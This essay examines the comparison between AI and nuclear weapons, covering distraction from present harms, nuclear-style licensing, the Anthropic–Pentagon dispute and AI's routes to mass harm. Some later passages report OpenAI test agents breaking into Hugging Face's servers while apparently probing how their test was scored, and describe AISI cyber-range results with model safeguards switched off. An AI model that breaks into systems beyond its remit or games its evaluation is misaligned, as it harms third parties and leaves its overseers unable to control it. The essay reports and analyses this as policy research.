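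Weaker evidence suggests that extinction isn't an especially gripping subject for most people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns about it have failed to mobilise the public for long. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they concluded that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to care about AI safety, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail. Talk of extinction therefore probably doesn't make ordinary people care less about present harms, at least over the short periods anyone has tested.

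### Distracting lawmakers

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether institutions could be distracted even when voters are not. Wodecki reports that Brakel, speaking at Cannes, defended catastrophic warnings by citing two government measures, the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Brakel said the order dealt with bias, housing and unemployment, and also tried to address existential risk through rules for systems trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Buolamwini, who had worried that talk of extinction would divert lawmakers' attention, welcomed the order as comprehensive.

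Brakel's examples show that one law can cover both kinds of harm. He also made the bolder claim that talk of existential risk had brought more attention to problems like bias and breaches of privacy, but the AI Act is poor evidence for that. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, two years before the wave of extinction warnings, and the proposal already included rules on AI in hiring, credit and policing. Lawmakers added the rules for the most powerful general-purpose models later.

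AlgorithmWatch argues that talk of AI catastrophe diverted European policymakers from present harms. It says official documents on AI risk used to discuss problems like discrimination and never mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the statement that places AI alongside nuclear war and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. According to AlgorithmWatch, she pushed to weaken the AI Act "a few months later". If this refers to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, the gap was more than two years, which makes the speech a less likely cause.

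The Omnibus is still the best European evidence for the critics. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, it came into force in July 2026 and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These systems include many used in hiring and policing. The duties for the most powerful models had already applied since August 2025, so Europe delayed many of its protections against present harms and kept the rules that deal with catastrophe. But the Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards weren't ready, and companies had lobbied for a delay because of the cost. Neither reason involved extinction. The same package also addresses a present harm by banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

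President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, ending its provisions on both discrimination and catastrophe. That May he signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent.

Hanna has made a claim about California that can be tested more directly. In the podcast about Sanders, she said this kind of policymaking was crowding out other issues. Her example was SB 1047, the vetoed bill on catastrophic risks, which she said had foreclosed policy on discrimination, labour protections, copyright and data transparency. But in September 2024, the month of the veto, Newsom signed 17 other AI bills. One requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and others protect performers from digital copies of themselves and people from sexual deepfakes.

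Hanna has a better case on discrimination and labour. A bill against discrimination by automated systems died in the same session. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, the milder law on catastrophic risks, but vetoed a bill that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers, saying it was too broad. Business groups had fought both failed bills, and their opposition explains the failures at least as well as a lack of attention does. Newsom also signed a law in 2025 requiring companion chatbot providers to adopt safeguards for suicidal users.

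The distraction is easier to see in what politicians choose to discuss. Three of the four roundtables on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 dealt mainly with catastrophic dangers, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies were already handling present harms. In the US Senate, Chuck Schumer devoted one of his nine AI forums to doomsday scenarios and asked the guests for their probability of doom. Bender and Hanna, guests on KQED, think this was the wrong question, but other forums in the series dealt with workers, elections, privacy and copyright. Some lawmakers have taken the critics' advice. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts the House of Lords' warning that exaggerated fears about humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

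Even Sanders is a mixed example. Hanna complained that he mentioned data centres and labour only in passing at his event on extinction. But a few weeks earlier, Maréchal had attended a press conference he held with leaders of unions for nurses, teachers, flight attendants and car workers, which impressed her apart from a few phrases about doom in his opening remarks.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest count of the AI risks officials write about. It used a language model to classify 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 by the risks they covered. Security, robustness and failures of governance came up more often than most social, economic and environmental risks, and most documents that mentioned a risk gave it no more than a few sentences. This fits the complaint that officials neglect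 some present harms, but it doesn't show that concern about extinction displaced them. A document about security may well be about ordinary hacking, and newer dangers such as AI systems interacting with one another also got little attention. The count also mixes proposals with laws in force and leaves out general laws, such as those against discrimination in hiring, that apply to AI without mentioning it.

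Some progressives in Washington hope to avoid the competition between present harms and existential risk by supporting rules that help with both. Maréchal told Bender and Hanna that this is impossible because the existential risk is made up. But a rule can protect people even if some of its supporters are wrong about why it is needed. Bender and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors shared the pause letter's wish for watermarks. The overlap is limited, though, since a duty to report catastrophic incidents would not have helped Robert Williams, who was wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

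Talk of catastrophe has clearly taken up some of officials' time, but on the evidence so far, it has not stopped lawmakers from acting on present harms. Where they failed to act, lobbying is a more convincing explanation, though nobody knows what they would have passed without the talk of catastrophe.

### Distracting funders

The funding figures are incomplete. The Ford Foundation supports several groups that work on present harms. In 2021, it gave the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by Buolamwini, $570,000 over five years and DAIR $1 million over three years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave the League another $1.33 million over three years and DAIR another $1.1 million over two years. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on such problems, and in October 2025 a coalition of ten foundations promised $500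 million over five years for work on AI's effects on democracy, jobs and education.

So funding for work on present harms did not stop. But foundations take months to decide on a grant, and a few grants from one foundation are a small sample. ChatGPT probably increased funding on every side of the debate, so groups working on present harms could have received more than before but less than they would have without the warnings. No published estimate seems to separate ChatGPT's effect on funding from the effect of the warnings.

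Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of the largest donors to work on extinction risk from AI, has also given heavily to fight malaria. If he had spent less on AI safety, the difference might have gone to mosquito nets rather than to groups that work on AI's present harms, such as the Algorithmic Justice League.

A longer version of the charge holds that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI companies, which then do more harm and get less scrutiny. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry about extinction.

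The clearest example in the critics' favour comes from public spending. Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of fears about the most advanced AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias, one of the critics' main concerns. But the government also gave it work on crimes people already commit with AI, including making child sexual abuse images, so it didn't simply drop present harms in favour of future ones. The charge remains unproven for funders as a whole.

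### A cost of the comparison

The distraction matters less if the danger drawing the attention is real. Maréchal thinks superintelligence is imaginary, so she considers any time the Senate spends on it wasted. Someone who sees a one in twenty chance of extinction would consider that time well spent, and might complain that talk of bias distracts from extinction. Counting hearings or grants can't settle their disagreement.

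Comparing AI with nuclear weapons could distract people from present harms whether or not the comparison is sound. This distraction would be an effect of making the comparison, not a difference between the two technologies. People who make the comparison should take that risk seriously, especially when they could give the same warning without it.

The nuclear age had its own neglected victims. In the early 1950s, American health officials found dangerous levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in the mines that supplied uranium for the bomb programme. The government needed the uranium and for years did little to protect the miners, many of whom were Navajo. Hundreds died of lung cancer. Congress apologised and offered compensation in 1990. The Soviet Union did have the bomb, as the officials who put the arms race ahead of the miners' health believed, even though they were wrong to neglect the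 miners.

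## Arguments that hold the speakers to their own comparison

Some opponents accept the nuclear comparison for the sake of argument and ask why the people who make it don't treat AI like a nuclear weapon. Newport, for example, said that companies that expected disaster would stop building AI. Critics of the industry usually want the speakers to accept stricter rules, while optimists want the comparison to look absurd.

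A speaker who fails this test may not believe what he says. But he may also believe it and be careless, or his belief may not require the conduct his opponents expect. In each case, his warning about AI could still be true, just as a doctor who smokes can be right that smoking is harmful.

The US government once failed to guard real nuclear weapons as carefully as their danger required. In 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos laboratory. At one base they saw fighter aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs, guarded by a single young American soldier with a rifle. The bombs could have destroyed a city, even though a sceptic could have asked whether a government this casual really thought they were dangerous. Agnew pressed for electronic locks, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for the weapons in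 Europe.

The builders' conduct is still some evidence of how dangerous a technology is, because they know things about it that outsiders don't. If they are relaxed about it in private, outsiders have a reason to relax a little too. But that reason is only as good as the builders' judgement, and people can get used to almost any danger when they earn their living from it.

### Nuclear rules for AI companies

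Heidy Khlaaf, who used to assess the safety of nuclear plants, has said that certifying a plant's safety takes thousands of documents. Planning, licensing and building a reactor can take ten years or more, according to DailyAI. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, an essay for TIME, Khlaaf (2023) asked why AI companies that compare AI's dangers to nuclear ones resist similar rules.

Her main example was Altman, who had signed the 2023 extinction statement (Goudarzi, 2023). He wanted an agency to license powerful models, much as regulators license nuclear plants, but he objected to Europe's planned AI Act and said OpenAI's existing systems were not high-risk. OpenAI's founders wrote that an international regulator should focus on existential risk and leave other issues to individual countries.

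Khlaaf thinks safety engineering rules out this separation between present faults and future catastrophes. Nuclear plant engineers assume that small faults can combine into a disaster, so regulators examine everything from the fuel to the software and the concrete. She cites the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Canada, which she traces to a small software bug. The bug silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, so the operators didn't realise that power lines were failing, and about 50 million people lost electricity. If today's models are the foundations of a future AGI, she argues, companies need to control the models' faults now, including discrimination and help with disinformation or hacking.

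Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, explain where the main ideas of nuclear safety came from. Put together, the rules ask four things of a plant's operator:

- The operator must say what could go wrong. Engineers define "design-basis accidents", such as a burst cooling pipe, which the plant has to withstand without harm to people or the environment.
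- The plant needs several layers of protection, so that one still works if another fails. In a typical reactor, metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel surrounds the tubes, and a thick containment building surrounds the vessel.
- Engineers estimate how often things will fail. They trace chains of faults and calculate the chance that the core melts, then the chance that radiation escapes, and finally how many people it would make ill or kill.
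- The operator needs permission before it starts the reactor. In Britain it has to present a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the plant is safe enough. American operators submit a similar analysis, and in either country the regulator can refuse.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which introduced these calculations, relied on uncertain data about equipment and left out causes such as earthquakes and ageing parts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distanced itself from the study in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, and the operators cut back the cooling water, partly because of a misleading light on the control panel. The study had identified small leaks and human error as among the biggest risks. The accident supports Khlaaf's point about small faults, but it also shows the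 value of layers of protection, because the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material.

An AI model's hazards are much harder to define than a reactor's. A reactor has one job, but a general-purpose model does whatever its users ask, so nobody can list every accident it might cause. Its failure rates are also harder to estimate. Valves fail more or less at random, so engineers can test many of them to learn how often they fail. But a person who wants to get past a model's safeguards keeps trying until something works and then tells other people, so a safeguard that fails once in a thousand tests may fail every time a week later.

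Khlaaf avoids much of this difficulty because she asks for nuclear methods only in high-risk applications of AI, where engineers know what the system is for. She opposes a general licence for AI. Because AI systems consist of ordinary hardware and software, she says, it would restrict computing as a whole and reserve its building blocks for a privileged few. Horowitz and Kahn want to drop the nuclear framework, but their position is fairly close to hers. They argue in AI Frontiers that the framework distracts from "practical, sector-specific governance".

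Khlaaf doesn't accept the comparison herself. Scientists studied in detail how a nuclear catastrophe could happen, even during the Manhattan Project, while she sees no scientific basis for saying how or when AGI will emerge. So her argument can't show that AI needs nuclear rules because it is as dangerous as a bomb. It shows that people who say it is that dangerous owe the public a reason for resisting the rules. (She would regulate present systems anyway, because of the harm they already do.)

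Altman had a reasonable answer in 2023. Nuclear regulators don't treat a hospital's store of isotopes like a power station, so someone can consistently want strict rules for the most powerful models and light ones for the rest. That answer has been weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's servers. It is hard to argue that only future systems need strict rules after a current one has done that.

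AI companies have also begun to borrow the safety case. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it reviews one before releasing a model that has reached certain levels of dangerous capability. It extended the practice to large-scale internal use of models that might speed up AI research. This answers Khlaaf's demand that someone should have to argue for a system's safety in advance. But a company that writes its own safety case, judges it and decides when it needs one does both the operator's job and the regulator's. It may hold back a model, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but nobody outside can make it do so. Safety cases that deal only with catastrophic capabilities also leave out the smaller faults that Khlaaf thinks lead to catastrophes.

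### Loosening nuclear rules to power AI

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that while the heads of AI companies compare AI with nuclear danger, their companies' demand for electricity is helping to weaken safety rules for nuclear power.

AI companies hope to get between five and fifty gigawatts of extra power from nuclear energy by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop, so fifty gigawatts would require about fifty new reactors in a few years. Manufacturers hope to build small modular reactors more quickly, but these are unlikely to make up the shortfall, since only five are in operation after decades of work.

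The pressure is therefore to change the safety rules. Regulators assume that every dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. They also require operators to keep exposure as low as they reasonably can, even when it is already below the legal limit. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both principles and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order named AI among the industries that nuclear energy could power. Guerra and Khlaaf object that nobody has produced a well-tested replacement for these principles, and that the order made the NRC less independent.

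They are just as worried about plans to save time by having language models draft the licensing documents. The documents exist so that engineers will think through how a plant could fail and explain why it is safe, and a model could produce them without anyone doing that thinking. It would also need access to sensitive nuclear information, which might leak and help somebody build a bomb. Both women favour nuclear energy, and Guerra says on the AI Now Institute's website that "it's safe because we make it safe".

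All this makes the companies look more inconsistent than they are. Governments set the nuclear rules, and nuclear engineers were complaining about slow licensing long before ChatGPT. Scientists also disagree about how harmful very small doses of radiation are. The French Academy of Sciences questioned the standard assumption in 2005, and the US National Academies defended it a year later. A company head could sincerely think that reactors have too many rules and AI has too few. But he would find it awkward to recommend nuclear licensing as a model for AI while his company benefits from weakening it.

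### "Would you open source the manhattan project?"

Optimists used the same kind of argument in March 2024, in an exchange on X about Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk had sued partly because the company no longer published its work. The investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, defended the company, and Andreessen accused him of lobbying to ban open-source AI.

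Khosla replied to Andreessen, "would you open source the manhattan project?" He added that AI was "more serious for national security" (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). Khosla was assuming the comparison. Andreessen had never compared AI with the bomb, so the question doesn't hold him to anything he had said.

In his reply, Andreessen held Khosla to his own comparison. Andreessen asked readers to assume that AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, then listed what OpenAI would need: strict vetting of staff, constant internal surveillance, and hardened buildings with armed guards around the clock. He wrote that AI companies instead had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". He said a Chinese agent could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops, and he supposed that China was already downloading everything each night. He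 concluded that the government must nationalise OpenAI immediately.

Andreessen did not mean this seriously. In a follow-up post he called every part of it "absurd" and wrote, "AI isn't nukes, it's math." Hetzner (2024) explains in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* that Andreessen was mocking people like Khosla, whom he called "AI authoritarians". He argued that the comparison must be wrong because it leads to nationalisation, which he considered absurd.

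Khosla accepted part of the conclusion of Andreessen's satire, which turned out to be fairly good advice on security. He agreed that the government should protect the most advanced AI from theft and require companies to accept the protection. Agreeing to change one's conduct is the simplest way to answer an argument of this kind, because it removes the inconsistency. Musk, who was suing OpenAI, also thought that a foreign state could easily steal its secrets.

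The argument that wartime security calls for nationalisation is weak even for the real Manhattan Project. The government owned the plants and the bombs but hired private companies to do much of the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford and remained a private company. Despite the armed guards, Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Fuchs could hand over only a description of the bomb, whereas stolen weights are a finished model, so Khosla has, if anything, more reason to worry about theft than the generals did in 1943.

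Khosla's comparison was also narrower than Andreessen's reply suggests. Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI* reports that he calls existential risk "nonsensical" and opposes open-source models because of China. His claim is about power between states. He told Andreessen that AI development should not slow down, because enemy states were a far bigger danger. The reply that AI is mathematics doesn't address this claim, since code-breaking was also largely mathematics and governments kept it very secret during the war.

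### Can a private company keep a bomb?

In 2026 some commentators argued that, if Amodei was right about AI, his company should not keep control of it. They were responding to a dispute over a $200 million agreement that Anthropic had signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake*, the agreement prohibited the military from using Claude, Anthropic's model, to spy on Americans or to build weapons that kill without human oversight. In February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic and three other companies to permit "all lawful purposes".

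The Pentagon was understandably worried that Anthropic might refuse to help defend against an attack. In December Emil Michael, a senior defence official, asked Amodei whether Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons would make it refuse to help if missiles were flying towards the United States and its AI could stop them. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the answer outraged Michael.

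In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the end of the week to waive the restrictions. Otherwise the Pentagon would use a Korean War-era law to commandeer the company's technology, or declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could stop other government contractors from working with it. In Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026), Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory" because the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security and Claude as essential to it. After he refused, the administration declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to OpenAI.

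On 2 March Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, turned Amodei's nuclear comparison against him. Gruber (2026) quotes the central passage, which argues in these steps:

1. Amodei says that AI is becoming as powerful as nuclear weapons, or more so.
2. Nuclear weapons limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, but not North Korea.
3. A company that controls AI of this kind is building a power base that could rival the US military.
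4. The government has every reason to destroy a private company that owned nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military.
5. So Anthropic must leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy it or remove Amodei.

Thompson granted that current models were nowhere near this powerful. His argument depends on where Amodei says AI is going.

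Two weeks later, *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) turned the argument into a story. In 1945 the McBombalds Corporation, which makes fast food and weapons, has two atomic bombs to sell. Its head, Oppenheimer, offers them to President Truman only with a switch that disarms them near cities, while the company keeps its own arsenal without the switch. Torenberg thinks we live in this world if Anthropic is right about AI. He works for Andreessen's firm, whose co-founder says AI is nothing like a nuclear weapon. The story is consistent with that view because Torenberg argues from Anthropic's premise.

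In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, economics blogger Noah Smith reluctantly agrees, although Amodei is his friend. He argues that a state can't make laws or protect people if somebody else can defeat it by force. Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs, he writes, and a company that demands full control of an AI as powerful as a bomb is asking for an exception to that rule.

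Many readers took Thompson's essay as a defence of the government. Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, called it a case for fascism, while Gruber read it as a case against rule by corporations. Stratechery's *Higher Powers and Lower Macs* had described Anthropic's position as "intolerable". Thompson told the talk show TBPN that he meant intolerable to people with power, not to him. He was predicting what governments do, and regretted not saying so clearly. The argument is fairly persuasive as a prediction, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to refuse. Wiblin (2026), who has long argued for government oversight of AI, makes this objection. He thinks the essay slides from predicting what powerful people will do to claiming that everyone else should accept it.

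Anthropic had also asked for less than Thompson's argument suggests. In a statement quoted by DW, Amodei accepted that the Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon), "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said the company had never objected to a particular operation. Refusing to supply a product for two uses is different from keeping a private arsenal. DuPont, for example, insisted on leaving the bomb business after the war, and General Electric took over at Hanford in 1946. The government didn't try to ruin DuPont. But DuPont left the plutonium behind, while Anthropic keeps its models, so Smith's question about who should possess them remains even if Anthropic was entitled to refuse the contract.

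Nuclear history also suggests how a state might answer Smith's question. With the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress made all fissile material government property, whoever had produced it. In 1954 it let private companies into nuclear power under licence. These laws applied to every company, whatever its relations with officials. Amodei could accept such a law for AI, keep his comparison, and still object to a punishment aimed at his company alone. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI whom Smith quotes, thinks that private firms probably shouldn't set policy for the military through contracts, but that the Pentagon should have responded by cancelling its contract with Amodei's company.

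Wiblin also holds the government to the comparison. He argues that a government that had just concluded that companies were building something like private nuclear weapons would worry about all of them. It would guard their designs against China, propose laws to Congress, and try to keep AI researchers on its side. Instead, the actual government punished one company over the terms of a contract and signed a contract with OpenAI, whose looser terms, in his view, don't make it safe. Wiblin accepts much of Thompson's general argument but sees little sign that it explains the Pentagon's actions.

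Andreessen thought the dispute had exposed hypocrisy, writing that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin answers that people can support a fire chief's power to close streets and still object when he closes them to collect bribes. Andreessen's own firm is open to a similar charge, because it had warned against government control of AI for years before Torenberg defended such control.

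Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, made a democratic version of the argument. He argued that even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian, and he wants elected leaders to do that, not executives. Wiblin replies with a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to want AI companies to restrict military use of their products as to want the military to use them freely. The poll is a weak answer, since voters normally control the military through Congress, not through a supplier's terms of sale. Thompson is closer to Anthropic on this point than his essay suggested. He told TBPN that he shares the company's fear of mass surveillance and wants Congress to outlaw it, because otherwise the decision falls to an official or a private executive.

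## Whether AI could do harm on the scale of nuclear weapons

Thompson, Smith and Torenberg all argue from Amodei's premise that AI is becoming as powerful as nuclear weapons, but none of them tests it. A computer program produces no blast or radiation, so the premise depends on how else AI could kill people and whether anything would stop it first.

### How a bomb kills and how AI might

The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Its heat burned people in the open and started fires across the city, its blast knocked down buildings, and its radiation kept killing survivors for weeks. According to an early American report quoted on the blog Isegoria, 93 per cent of people within 1,000 feet of the point below the explosion died. The bomb's designers were so sure it would work that they did not test one of that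 type first.

Nobody knows exactly how many people it killed. The same early report gives 66,000. A Japanese estimate made six months after the bombing, which the United Nations repeated in 1967, gives 78,000 (Atomic Archive, *How Many Were killed?*). The Radiation Effects Research Foundation, which studies the survivors, puts the deaths in 1945 at 90,000 to 140,000 (reported by Warbird Forum). The estimates differ partly because the city was in chaos, nobody was sure how many people had been there, and some bodies left no trace (History Hit, *How Many People Died in the Hiroshima and Nagasaki Bombings?*).

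AI can't do anything like this by itself. To kill people it has to work through something else, where a defence may hold or fail:

- Computers. Someone uses AI to break into the systems that run a hospital or a power grid, or an AI system does it unprompted. Engineers can repair the weakness beforehand, disconnect the machines or restore them from backups.
- Laboratories. AI helps someone make a pathogen or a poison. That person still needs materials, equipment and skill, and doctors may be able to contain the disease.
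- Weapons. AI picks targets, or gives a false warning to the people who control nuclear missiles. In September 1983 a Soviet computer system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.
- People. AI persuades or tricks them into hurting others, and somebody else may stop them.

The extra steps usually make harm slower. A missile travels between continents in about half an hour and leaves nothing to defend after it explodes, whereas a company may have weeks to notice an intruder in its network. But software can also spread very quickly. In 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes.

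The steps also make harm less certain. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a plan with seven steps, each with an even chance of working, succeeds less than once in a hundred tries. She thinks AI helps a lot with finding information and materials, but much less with the manual work that follows. If AI made one of the seven steps certain, the chance of success would only double, to about 1.6 per cent. If it raised every step to 80 per cent, the chance would be about 21 per cent. The argument therefore depends on how many steps AI improves, and on the attacker being unable to repeat a failed step.

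None of this sets an upper limit on the harm. Unlike a bomb, a virus can keep spreading after its release. Smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs in 1519 and 1520, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. That is many times the toll at Hiroshima, although smallpox passed from person to person and took months. And if a false warning from an AI system ever started a nuclear war, the harm would include all the deaths in that war. The difference between direct and indirect harm is therefore a good reason to think an AI catastrophe less certain than the effects of a bomb, but not to think it would be smaller.

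### LeCun's turbojet

LeCun thinks the danger is too far off to worry about. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, he called the idea that AI gravely threatens humanity "preposterously ridiculous", as Taylor (2023) reports in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. He had no doubt that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he thought this was many years away. He said that asking how to make such machines safe was like asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented it. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. He added that an AI system would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that people wouldn't build a system if they realised it wasn't safe.

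He has a point about timing, because engineers can't do much detailed safety work on a machine that nobody has designed. But the history of jet travel is less reassuring than he suggests. In 1954 two Comet airliners broke up in the air within three months, killing everyone on board. Investigators found metal fatigue in the cabin, and manufacturers learned to build stronger planes. Learning from accidents works well when an accident kills dozens of people and others can study the wreckage, but it would work badly for an accident on the scale of a nuclear war.

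A reliable jet engine also does nothing to prevent deliberate harm. Air forces put turbojets in bombers, which could then deliver nuclear weapons faster.

The history of nuclear weapons offers a test of the claim that people won't build what they know to be dangerous. In October 1949, scientific advisers led by Oppenheimer recommended that the United States not develop the hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to continue, partly because the Soviet Union had recently tested its first atomic bomb. AI companies paused some of their work in 2026, but pressure from rivals could also lead them to build systems they know to be dangerous.

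LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which has raised more than $1 billion to build a different kind of AI. In a lecture in April 2026, he said that "AI sucks" and that large language models fool people by handling language well but are helpless in the physical world. He considers them more or less a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence (Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026)). At best, he said, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path.

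In the same lecture he warned about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. He said that almost none of them can predict the results of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous". He was conceding that a system can be dangerous because it is limited, which doesn't contradict his 2023 remarks, since those were about machines taking over the world. Even if his forecast about human-level intelligence is right, it doesn't show that today's models are harmless, because breaking into a computer network doesn't require understanding the physical world.

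### Attacks on computer networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated company networks it builds, called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete control of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

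By May a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Cooling Tower is closer to what people fear, because it includes the kind of computers that control industrial machinery. The report also estimates the longest hacking task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model could finish with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February its estimate was every 4.7 months, and the newest models then beat that trend too.

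These networks were easy targets, so AISI spent five months building a harder one called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing secret commercial research. An American security firm helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network had a separate section for research and automatic protection on its machines, and its builders had not deliberately added any way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had taken control of the research section in every completed run. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

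AISI gave the models a goal and no instructions for reaching it. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which is less than many security consultants charge for an hour. (Some news reports gave about five hours, evidently for a quicker run.)

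AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with attacks. No security staff were watching the network, one of Windows' stronger protections was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI expects that more money, better tools or human help would improve the models' results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably true of the models' skill, but not necessarily of their chances against a real company with security staff watching its network.

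In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably get into any well-protected organisation. But he thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. He expects open-weight models to catch up during 2027, and nobody will be able to keep their safeguards switched on.

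AI agents alone carried out one attack on a real company. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack several days before OpenAI realized that its own agents were probably responsible. LeCun's off switch existed the whole time, but it was of little use while OpenAI didn't know it needed to press it. Nobody died, and the agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how their test was scored, according to METR, a research group that investigated the attack.

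People have also used AI in attacks on governments. In late November 2026, an AI-assisted attack hit the British ministry that pays pensions and benefits. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that millions of claimants still couldn't use many of the ministry's online services on the fifth day. The government has not said who was responsible or how much the AI contributed.

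All this falls far short of mass death, though computer attacks do sometimes kill. After criminals hit a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals in 2024, one of the hospital trusts found that a long wait for a result had contributed to a patient's death. To kill many thousands, an attacker would probably have to cut off electricity or water over a large area and keep it off despite engineers' efforts to restore it. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within about six hours by driving to the substations and throwing the switches by hand. An attack on many countries at once, which AI could make easier, would be much harder to repair. No test so far has included engineers working to restore service, so the tests don't show whether they would succeed.

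### Novices in a laboratory

Disease is the more plausible route to deaths on a nuclear scale, and AI models do very well in written tests on the subject. According to a researcher at METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists in early 2025 on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities. The researcher helped to run the largest experiment on whether such knowledge lets a beginner do the laboratory work.

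Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous subjects switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, in a properly equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, which used a harmless virus and together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence.

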